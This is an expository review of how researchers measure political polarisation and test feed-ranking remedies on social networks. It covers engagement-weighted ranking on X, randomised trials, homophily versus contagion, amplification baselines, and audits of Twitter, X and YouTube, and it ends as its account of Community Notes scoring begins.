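# Testing remedies for polarisation on large social networks

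## Polarisation, feed ranking and what a test of a remedy must show

Political polarisation is the division of a population into opposing camps. Writers use the word for the camps' dislike of each other, the distance between their policy positions, and the lack of contact between them. Large social networks such as Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit came into the debate because their software chooses and orders much of what users see and favours posts likely to draw a reaction. Critics argue that this software deepens division as a by-product, because sensational posts and posts that confirm a reader's political identity draw reactions easily. Researchers have proposed many changes to feeds, platform rules and users' habits, and a growing number of studies test whether these changes work.

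There is still dispute over how much platforms are to blame for polarisation. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed the behavioural research and concluded that ranking algorithms on average steer people toward moderate material, and that extreme material mostly reaches people who went looking for it. They also found that much of the causal research does not support the claim that social media drives wider social harms. Their review covers false and extremist content, so it does not rule out effects from posts that are merely hostile. Changing the feed might also reduce polarisation that began elsewhere, which is a reason to test remedies before the cause is settled.

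### Dislike, disagreement and separation

Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side. Researchers usually measure it with the feeling thermometer, on which survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the respondent's own, so someone who rates their own party 75 and the other 20 has a gap of 55. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with redesigned feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, reports that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades. The gap can narrow because people warm to their opponents or cool toward their own party, and both happened in that experiment.

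Issue polarisation is the distance between people's positions on policy questions. A simple measure scores each respondent's answers from 0 (furthest left) to 100 (furthest right) and takes the difference between the average scores of the two parties' supporters. Good surveys separately measure people's own positions and the positions they believe others hold.

Segregation describes how little the audiences or contacts of different political groups overlap. It is a property of the network, not of any person in it. One common measure, the isolation index, is the average conservative share of the audience at the news sources conservatives visit, minus the average conservative share at the sources liberals visit. If the two averages are 70% and 40%, the index is 30 points. It is zero when both groups visit the same sources and 100 when they share none.

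The three quantities often rise together, but not always. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, treats polarised opinion and network segregation as separate conditions that may together form an echo chamber, and it stresses that researchers must infer a user's opinion and exposure independently. If researchers infer opinions from the accounts people follow, their measure of opinion already includes segregation, so the two will appear to be related even if they are not.

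Dislike of the other side and disagreement with it can also change separately. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which the "Outgroup-Agree" condition lowered affective polarisation by 4.8 points. The polarisation of participants' own attitudes did not detectably change (it fell by 0.7 points), but they came to see the two sides as closer on the issues. The opposite pattern also occurs. According to Stray and colleagues' summary, when Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds, the results for political opinions were mixed and affective polarisation did not change.

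*A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for the asymmetry. Its model places voters along a line, divides them at a boundary into a left group and a right group, and defines affective polarisation as the average animosity across all voters. If positions become more polarised around the boundary, average animosity rises. The reverse does not follow, because other shifts in the distribution of voters can also raise animosity. A fall in animosity is therefore weak evidence of a fall in disagreement, and researchers disagree over which of the two a remedy should reduce.

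### How an engagement-ranked feed works

Feed ranking is the automatic choice and ordering of the posts a user sees. Engagement means recorded reactions to posts, including clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. X offers the clearest view of how ranking comes to depend on engagement, because it has published several versions of large parts of its ranking code since 2023.

When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of the code and counted about 1,700 candidates per request. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has liked before. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old.

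A statistical model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in various ways. X (2026) lists fifteen reactions that its system predicts. Most are positive, such as liking, replying, reposting or pausing to read. Four show displeasure: marking the post as uninteresting, muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

Next the system combines the predictions into one score. It multiplies each predicted probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

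score = *w*(like) × *p*(like) + *w*(reply) × *p*(reply) + …

Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a reaction, which is a forecast and can be accurate or inaccurate, from its weight, which is the platform's judgement of what the reaction is worth. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights it published in August 2026 lowered the reply to 5.0.

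An invented example shows how a weight can change the order of posts. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a holiday photograph and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a political jibe, the chances are 4% and 2%. Under the 2023 weights, counting only likes and replies, the photograph scores 0.235 and the jibe 0.29, so the jibe ranks higher. Changing only the reply weight, to 5.0, gives scores of 0.15 and 0.12, which puts the photograph first. The effect on a whole feed may be slight, however. When Li and Gao applied the 2026 weights in their reconstruction of the system, the order of posts barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means an identical order).

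In the August 2026 code, the penalty for a report is 234 and the credit for a like is 0.5. These weights apply to the chance that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not to the number of reports or likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, explains why people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The chance of a report is usually tiny, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

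The system then sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list, after some adjustments. In the 2025 code, for instance, the default setting multiplied the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75. Finally, the platform logs what the user does with each post. The user's recent reactions become inputs to the next round of predictions, and engineers periodically retrain the model on the accumulated records of many users.

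The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms often adjust their ranking weights, and X had already revised its 2023 release once when the piece was written. Bekavac and Mayer stress that outsiders also cannot confirm that published code is the code in use. An experiment that compares a new feed with "the normal feed" therefore compares it with the ranking the company was using at the time.

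Exposure is what a user is shown, and engagement is what the user does with it. Engagement is easier for outsiders to observe, but it is a misleading substitute for exposure. Budak and colleagues cite a study of Facebook links in which fake-news sites drew 7.0% of clicks on links with 100 or more public shares, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking system gives to some content compared with a stated alternative feed, so its measured size depends on the alternative chosen. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's algorithmic For You feed with its chronological Following feed and found that the For You feed amplified right-leaning content for left-leaning users by more than 22%.

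### Four parts that move together

The feed ranking, what users choose to read and react to, who follows whom, and what authors decide to post all shape one another.

Feed ranking and users' reactions form a feedback loop. Reactions train the ranking, the ranking determines what users see next, and what they see shapes their later reactions. Suppose a user writes an angry reply to a stranger's political post. The log records a reply, and the ranking places more posts like it near the top of the user's feed. After a week of seeing them, the user follows the author, perhaps to keep arguing. The ranking then stops lowering the author's posts for coming from a stranger. Meanwhile, the author notices which posts get replies and writes more like them, and other users see those posts too.

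Authors are the part of the loop that discussions of "the algorithm" most easily leave out. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) that platforms have amplified a small set of extreme voices who dominate discussion and mislead everyone else about what the public believes. If he is right, a remedy that changed only what readers see but left those authors with the same reasons to post would leave part of the loop intact. The platform's records reflect the combined effects of all four parts, so it is hard to tell from them alone how much each contributed.

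### The main remedies

Here, an intervention is a change to a feed, a platform rule or users' behaviour that is intended to reduce polarisation. Most proposals fall into six types.

- A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and so takes predicted engagement out of the ordering.
- Demotion of hostile posts moves insults, threats and expressions of outrage further down the feed, usually on the verdict of a text classifier.
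- Bridging favours content that wins approval from people who usually disagree, or content with qualities thought to ease division, such as curiosity and compassion.
- Adding news inserts posts from credible outlets that the user's feed would otherwise lack.
- Prompts ask users to change something themselves, for example to subscribe to a news outlet from the other side.
- Changes to sharing make it harder for posts to travel, in the extreme case by removing reshared posts from the feed.

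The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling. A chronological feed of posts from followed accounts is the obvious candidate.

Demotion and bridging require a judgement about the quality of a post or about who would approve of it, which an engagement log does not supply directly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) grew out of a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms. It describes much unused potential in non-engagement signals, and serious technical barriers to using them at scale, including the quantity and quality of the data.

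### What a randomised trial measures

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to a treated group, which sees the changed feed, or a control group, which sees the ordinary one. With enough people in each group, age, party, temperament and everything else will be roughly balanced between them. If the groups later differ by more than luck would produce, the intervention is the likely reason. The difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect of the intervention.

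An average can hide large effects on a small group of users. Budak and colleagues cite evidence that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election. A remedy aimed at such material could drastically change the feeds of that 1% while barely changing the average.

To compare results from different scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If thermometer gaps have an SD of 30 points, a fall of 3 points is an effect of 0.1 SD. Stray and colleagues found a fall of 0.027 SD in an index that combines thermometer ratings with comfort at having friends in the other party. On the thermometer alone, the gap fell by 1.5 points. That drop is far too small to notice in any one person, but it equals about two and a half years of the long-run American increase.

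A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations*, the "Ingroup-Disagree" condition lowered affective polarisation by 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 5.6. That range excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation. The "Outgroup-Agree" condition lowered attitude polarisation by 0.7 points, but the interval runs from a fall of about 2.5 to a rise of about 1.1, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a fall three times the size of the estimate. "No significant effect" often means only that the trial was too small to show whether there was an effect.

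People also leave trials, and they may do so for reasons related to the treatment. If a new feed irritates the angriest users and they uninstall it, the treated users who remain will look calmer than the control group even if the feed has calmed nobody. The standard protection is to analyse everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, including those who gave up on the first day. This tends to understate the feed's effect on those who use it, but it keeps the comparison fair. Stray and colleagues did not follow this rule strictly. Of the 17,095 people who installed their browser extension, they analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. They found no sign that dropout rates differed across the groups, which makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

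Anyone who proposes a remedy for a whole platform has three questions to answer. The first is whether the intervention caused the change. A well-run randomised trial is the most direct way to find this out for the people and period it covers.

The effect that matters is the full-rollout effect, the difference in outcomes between giving everyone on the platform the intervention and giving it to nobody. A trial that treats a few thousand people among millions leaves the people whose posts they read, and most of their friends, under the old system. Its analysis also assumes that one person's treatment does not alter another person's outcome, which may well be false on a social network. Stray and colleagues expect full adoption to have a larger effect, because people would have reason to write their posts differently, but they state that their design cannot estimate that effect.

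In the same experiment, treated users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD). They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.32 more minutes a day on X.

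## Why observed behaviour cannot separate the causes of amplification

A platform's records show what people did under the ranking they had, but choosing a remedy requires knowing what the same people would do under a different one. Two platforms with identical records can respond to a remedy in opposite ways. Statisticians call this an identification problem. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the standard definition, under which a quantity is identifiable if any two processes that differ in it also produce different distributions of observable data. If a quantity is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help, because the rival explanations will still fit equally well.

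### Two worlds with the same twelve reactions

Suppose a user reacts to 12 hostile posts for every 100 posts in the feed. That figure is the number of hostile posts shown multiplied by the share the user reacts to, so different combinations can produce it. In world A, the ranking shows 40 hostile posts and the user reacts to 30% of them. In world B, it shows 20 and the user reacts to 60%.

| | World A | World B |
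|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts shown per 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Share that draw a reaction | 30% | 60% |
| Reactions now | 12 | 12 |
| Reactions if the platform caps hostile posts at 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Reactions if a prompt lowers the reaction rate to 30% | 12 | 6 |

The cap halves reactions in world A and does nothing in world B, while the prompt does the reverse. A researcher with only the reaction counts cannot tell which remedy would work. The worlds may also differ in harm. The user in world A reads twice as much hostility, which matters a great deal if reading hostility causes dislike.

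Outside researchers often have no record of what users saw. For example, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) has no data on views, so it infers both what users saw and how readily they retweeted it from earlier retweets and posting activity. How it separates the two therefore depends on its model's assumptions.

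### What exposure logs add

The company knows what it showed each user, so it could tell from a log of exposures whether the user is in world A or world B, but not what a remedy would do.

The logged reaction rate is an average over only the posts that the ranking selected. Suppose that in world A half of the 40 hostile posts draw a reaction 45% of the time and the other half 15% of the time. The average is still 30% and the total is still 12 reactions. But a cap that removes the less engaging half leaves 9 reactions, where the simple calculation predicted 6. The log contains no reaction rate for hostile posts that the ranking never showed this user.

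A deeper difficulty is that the ranking learns what to show users from their earlier reactions. Two users in world A could have identical logs for this month but different histories. One has enjoyed political fights for years, and the ranking has learned this. The other replied to a few jibes in an election week, was shown more of them, and fell into the habit of replying. If the platform wiped both histories, the first user's reactions would probably recreate the old feed within weeks, while the second user's might never do so. A log going back to each user's first day would help, but it would still show how each user behaved under only one ranking.

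*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) states formally that interactions gathered under one recommendation policy do not directly reveal what a user's preferences would have been if another policy had operated from the start. To estimate those preferences, the paper infers the user's initial state from the interaction history, then predicts how the other policy would have changed it. The estimate can only be as accurate as the model of how preferences change.

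The loop can also distort the platform's estimates of what users like. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a toy film recommender that chooses films by its current estimate of each user's taste, collects ratings, and updates the estimate. In the example, the system wrongly estimates that two users have the same preferences, and its recommendations to them converge. Recommending films at random would break the loop but would clearly make the product worse. The paper's method instead keeps targeted recommendations and adjusts the estimates for the fact that earlier ratings determined which films the user was offered. This can correct the system's estimate of a user's tastes, but it does not show whether the feed helped to form them.

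*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) replaces the user with automated accounts. Several bots first watch the same sequence of videos, so YouTube has no basis for treating them differently. One bot then keeps copying a real user's choices while the others follow fixed rules. The rule-following bots show where the recommendations lead without the user's intentions, and the difference in partisanship between what they watch and what the copying bot watches is due to the user's preferences. This comparison covers only the period after the bots diverge, and earlier recommendations may already have shaped the history they share.

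Random assignment does not always separate the channels either. *Good Question!* (2026) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen questions an upvote on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. An upvote encourages the person who asked, but it also changes the question's place in the site's ranking, which can bring extra answers and attention. The experiment can measure the total effect of an upvote, but if the asker then contributes more, encouragement and extra visibility are both possible reasons. Earlier experiments with awards on Wikipedia avoided this problem because the awards did not affect any ranking.

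### Why "the share due to the algorithm" may have no single answer

Even if we knew the level of polarisation in every alternative scenario, we might not be able to give a single figure for the algorithm's share of it. Suppose polarisation is 10 on some scale when neither users nor the ranking algorithm favours hostile posts. It is 12 if only users favour them, 12 if only the algorithm does, and 20 if both do. The algorithm's bias therefore adds 2 points when users don't favour hostile posts and 8 when they do.

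Together, the two biases raise the score from 10 to 20. Removing the ranking's bias lowers it from 20 to 12, so the algorithm seems to account for 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the rise. But removing only the users' bias also lowers the score by 8, so the two shares add up to 160%. Adding the biased ranking to an unbiased world raises the score by only 2 points, so the algorithm's share could equally well be reported as 20%.

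The figures differ because 6 of the 10 points arise only when both biases are present. No available change to the platform has an effect of 5 points, which is the figure each side gets if those 6 are divided equally. Fixing the ranking while users stay as they are would remove 8 points, and this is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to do so. Changing the users as well would then remove only 2 more.

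D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied an interaction of this kind with real people. They showed participants ranked lists of ten news articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each participant clicked on one article and could then say they would like or share it. In the first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order and favoured those from their own side. After clicking, about half of those at the political extremes said they would like or share the article, compared with 30 to 40% of moderates and centrists.

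Because extreme readers react more often, a ranking that rewards likes and shares gives them extra influence over what others see. The model predicts weaker amplification under the same ranking if readers of all views reacted equally often. The amplification therefore depends on both the ranking rule and readers' behaviour.

In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as earlier participants clicked. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same order. The other gave an article 101 times as much weight when someone liked or shared it as when someone only clicked on it, and kept separate rankings for left, centre and right. In the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. The experiment had only three independent runs for each topic and version,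 too few for a significance test that treats each run as one observation. However, tests on smaller blocks of clicks gave the same pattern as tests on single clicks. The experiment also did not measure whether what people read changed their beliefs.

The experiment changed two features of the ranking at once. D'Ignazi and colleagues note that separating the features' effects would require testing all four combinations, as in the example with scores of 10, 12, 12 and 20. They tested the two missing combinations only in simulation, where personalisation did more than the reward for likes and shares to make the two sides' reading differ.

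### Homophily and influence

The network of who follows whom raises a similar problem. Suppose the accounts a user follows start posting insults, and a month later the user does too. The user may have picked up the habit from them, or may have followed them because of a shared taste for quarrels that showed in those accounts a little earlier. Social scientists call the first process influence or contagion, and they call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. The distinction matters for any remedy that relies on calm spreading. Treating one user also helps that user's followers if hostility passes along ties, but not if the resemblance is all homophily. If hostility does spread this way, the effect of a full rollout may be much larger than the effect in a small trial.

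Shalizi and Thomas show that observational data cannot in general distinguish social influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Their argument needs few assumptions. It assumes that people have lasting traits that the researcher does not observe, and that these traits affect both whom they befriend and how they behave. It also assumes that a person's past behaviour affects their own present behaviour, and can affect another person's only if a tie connects them.

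If Ian and Joey are friends, Joey's hidden traits are a clue to Ian's. Joey's behaviour last month is a clue to Joey's traits, and Ian's traits help to predict what Ian does this month. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's present behaviour even if neither friend affects the other. This remains true after controlling for Ian's own past behaviour, following the pair for longer or adding a third friend. The problem goes away only if the researcher can measure all the hidden traits that affect behaviour, or all those that affect friendship.

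Shalizi and Thomas also tested a popular way of detecting influence from one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, so a lopsided correlation looks like evidence of influence. Christakis and Fowler had used this reasoning in a well-known study of obesity. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people with homophily but no influence. The lopsidedness that the test looks for appeared in about 77% of the networks, when a sound test would have found it in about half.

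Conversely, copying between friends can look like an effect of people's own traits. In another of their simulations, people belonged to one of two social types, mostly had friends of their own type, and made choices by copying a random friend. Type had no effect on choice, yet after a few hundred steps it predicted choice well, and the association could reverse within a single run. A correlation between users' politics and the posts they share might arise in the same way, through copying among like-minded friends.

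The most ambitious of the partial remedies proposed since then uses the network itself to recover the hidden traits. If people befriend those who resemble them, the pattern of ties should reveal which cluster each person belongs to, and the analyst can then compare people in the same position. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, prove that this works in large networks under strict conditions. The network must have arisen exactly as one of two standard models describes, and the analyst must know which one and some of its details, such as the number of clusters. Any lasting trait that affects behaviour must either be fully reflected in a person's position or be unrelated to it. The effects of the different causes of behaviour must also simply add up. The proof treats the network as fixed, but ties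 on a large platform change constantly, partly because the platform recommends accounts to follow.

Um (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence*, relaxes part of this by allowing non-linear influence and carrying the uncertainty about people's positions into the final estimate. Um also finds that ignoring hidden homophily can make influence look too small as well as too large, so an analyst cannot treat the naive estimate as an upper limit. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (2021) instead uses variables that share the hidden causes but cannot transmit or receive the influence being studied. If an association appears where that influence could not have produced one, it gives a measure of the confounding. The method needs two such variables of different kinds, which are not easy to find on a social network.

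A more modest approach asks how strong hidden homophily would have to be to explain the data away. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, starts from an observed risk ratio: the chance that people act in some way when a contact has done so, divided by the chance when the contact has not. The true ratio is at least

observed ratio ÷ (*B*₁ × *B*₀), where each *B* = *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

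Here *a* is the largest factor by which the chance of acting can differ between hidden types of people, and *b* is the largest factor by which homophily can change the mix of types in the group being compared. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1.5 for both groups, each *B* is 1.2 and the divisor is 1.44. An observed ratio of 1.6 would then still indicate some influence, but a ratio of 1.3 would not. The analyst cannot estimate *a* and *b* from the data, so must justify the values chosen.

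Clark applies the method to the United States House of Representatives in 2008, when 58 members switched from opposing the bank bailout to supporting it within four days. The evidence that votes spread between colleagues holds up if a hidden trait is a quarter as strong as party membership, but not if it is half as strong. Clark considers both strengths reasonable, so the question remains open even for a few hundred legislators whose votes and working ties are unusually well documented.

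### Amplification compared with what?

Measured amplification can change many times over depending on which alternative feed the ranked feed is compared with. Suppose 30 of every 100 posts in a user's ranked feed are hostile. The table gives invented figures for three alternative feeds.

| Alternative feed | Hostile posts per 100 | Measured amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts only, still ranked by engagement | 25 | 20% |
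| Followed accounts only, newest first | 20 | 50% |
| Random posts from the whole platform | 5 | 500% |

All three percentages are correct. The first measures only the effect of adding posts from strangers. The second also includes the effect of how posts are ordered. The third includes the effect of the user's own decision to follow quarrelsome accounts, which few people would blame on the ranking.

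Published audits differ in whether they measure amplification as a ratio or a difference. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared users of the ranked timeline with a control group on a chronological one, and defined amplification of 50% to mean that the first group was 50% more likely to encounter a given set of tweets. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) also used a chronological timeline, but for individual accounts it subtracted the number of tweets in that timeline from the number in the ranked one. The choice affects which accounts appear most amplified. An author who goes from 1 appearance to 3 is amplified more than one who goes from 20 to 30 when measured by the ratio, but less when measured by the difference.

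Other audits use baselines other than the chronological feed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared what left- and right-leaning test accounts saw on X with what politically balanced accounts saw. An author whom X promoted equally to everyone would score zero on that measure. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used two baselines: what a test account received before TikTok had adapted to its interests, and what accounts with other interests received. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (2022) compared the number of people who saw an author's tweets with how much the author had posted and how many followers they had.

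A chronological baseline has practical complications too. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, X's personalised and chronological feeds drew on different pools of posts and ordered them differently, so comparing the feeds mixes the effects of both differences. Each test account also browsed both feeds, and its reactions in one could have altered what X showed it in the other.

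A more basic objection is that the chronological feed is not neutral, because users found many of the accounts they follow through the platform's earlier rankings, search results and suggestions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich demonstrate the consequence with a simulation of 100 accounts. The accounts are alike except that the ranking gives a few an unearned boost. Users have a 5% chance of following each account they are shown. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compare the favoured accounts' exposure under the ranking with their exposure in a chronological feed.

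When the boost was constant throughout, the measured amplification was zero, however large the boost, because the favoured accounts had gained so many followers that they filled the chronological feed too. When the ranking was fair for the first 50 rounds, the same comparison found that a large boost gave the favoured accounts about four times as much exposure. When the platform reduced an earlier boost, the accounts could appear to be suffering discrimination even though the ranking still favoured them. Real users choose whom to follow more carefully than the simulated users did, so the sizes of these effects mean little, but the direction of the error should be the same wherever past exposure wins followers.

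Lum and Lazovich suggest dropping the baseline for plainly harmful material and counting how many people see it. A trial that randomly assigns users to one of two specified feeds does not need a neutral baseline either, since it measures only the effect of switching from one feed to the other. But users in both groups still arrive with follow lists that the old system helped to build. If a chronological feed changes little in such a trial, one possible reason is that much of the old ranking's effect remains in the accounts people follow.

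## Audits and before-and-after studies of deployed platforms

When Twitter began using machine learning to rank its home timeline in 2016, it exempted a random 1% of users worldwide, who kept a chronological feed. The exempt group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. Because these users had never had a ranked home timeline, ranking probably had less influence on whom they followed than on whom other users followed.

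### Ranked and chronological timelines on Twitter

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, by a team of mostly Twitter employees, compared the exempt group with a 4% sample of everyone else. The team identified 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, then counted how many users in each group encountered at least one tweet from a given party between April and August 2020. A tweet counted as encountered if half of it stayed on screen for half a second.

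Ranking extended the reach of every major party in the study. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country, which is evidence against the idea that ranking favoured political extremes.

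For individual politicians, however, the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification. The two results are compatible because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 users in chronological feeds and 200 in ranked ones, so each has an amplification of 100%. If their audiences never overlap, the party's reach rises from 200 to 400, also an amplification of 100%. If their chronological audiences are separate but ranking shows both politicians to the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200 and its amplification is zero.

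The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison. Users with chronological feeds still saw posts shared by users with ranked ones. The researchers expect that this interference, in which one person's treatment changes another's outcome, shrank the measured differences. Twitter had also used earlier results from the same experiment to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed over the years. The study measured only exposure, so it cannot show whether the extra reach changed what anyone thought of the other side.

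*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compared two timelines for each participant. In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline and hid them during collection. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about the content of all these tweets and their reactions to them, with the tweets in random order.

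The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the chronological ones (0.24 SD each), and their authors seemed angrier (0.47 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Ranked political tweets also left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). Readers answered straight after reading a single tweet, and the researchers caution that the feelings may not last.

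For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see more like it. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 SD) but rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18 SD). The ranking therefore selected political tweets that people reacted to but did not say they wanted.

The researchers simulated one possible remedy, ranking by what people say they want, by sorting each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and keeping the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the fall in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between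 the two timelines.

Half of the pool came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the new timeline contained much less hostility and did not show people more tweets from their own side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Finding out whether such a change affects attitudes would still require a trial with real feeds.

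### Values, likes and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their general values instead of their opinion of each post. They recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 and collected each person's For You feed and posts from the accounts they followed. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be promoted to the For You feed.

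The ranking favoured posts expressing tradition, rule conformity and societal security, and disfavoured posts about caring and concern for others. The researchers compared this pattern with people's own priorities using a rank correlation, which is −1 when one ordering reverses the other. Participants' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the ranking amplified. The correlation with amplified values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

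The analysis appears to compare everyone with a single set of amplification estimates. If so, the partisan gap may only mean that Democrats' values differ more from those the ranking amplifies overall, and it would not show that X ranks posts differently for Democrats and Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the match was much weaker for replies, and slightly negative for Democrats' replies (−0.07). Because X gave predicted replies much more weight than predicted likes, arguing with a post could bring more posts like it.

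This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The data on participants' own behaviour contain 961 reactions from 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies, divided between two parties. The researchers did not observe anyone's feed changing after a reply, and they say the mechanism needs a causal test.

X has also changed the system since then. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who agreed that the prediction of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" in people's feeds. Bier said that X had recently boosted that prediction fifteenfold for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the quoted post, he did not define ragebait or explain how X measured it.

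### Bots that copy a user, then follow the recommendations

On a video site, each choice affects the next set of recommendations, so comparing two feeds at one moment misses much of what the recommender does. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* followed whole sequences of videos. The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a US panel of desktop users, 32 centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos from it. One bot then copied the person's next 60 choices. Of the other three, one always took the top "up next" video, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

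On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the person's viewing history. It also widened after a run of far-right videos. This suggests that such runs predict later far-right viewing because the person's interests have shifted, rather than because YouTube responds too strongly to them.

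A further experiment tested how quickly recommendations change when a viewer's habits change. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewing history and then switched to a centrist one. Far-right videos had almost vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A far-right history of 120 videos slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. If a prompt persuaded people to watch something else, sidebar recommendations might therefore reinforce the change sooner than homepage recommendations.

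The method's main weakness is that it may count the recommender's influence as the user's own preference. The copying bot replays videos that a real person watched while YouTube was making recommendations to them, so some of those choices may have come from the recommendations. The results show that letting the recommender make every choice would have moderated these people's viewing, but not what they would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations.

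The researchers also note that the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, that the panel excluded phones, and that every video received the political score of its channel. The findings apply only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender to reduce borderline content. Not all recommenders have a moderating effect. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 audits with automated accounts and found a skew towards Republican content.

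Bots have no attitudes to measure, so studies of persuasion need human participants. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested people in YouTube-style viewing sessions.

### How Community Notes scores a note

These audits describe existing rankings, whereas Community Notes is a case in which a platform replaced its rule for selecting notes with one designed to bridge political divides. The programme began on Twitter in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. At first, Birdwatch recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, so one political camp could get a note recommended if it made up enough of the raters.

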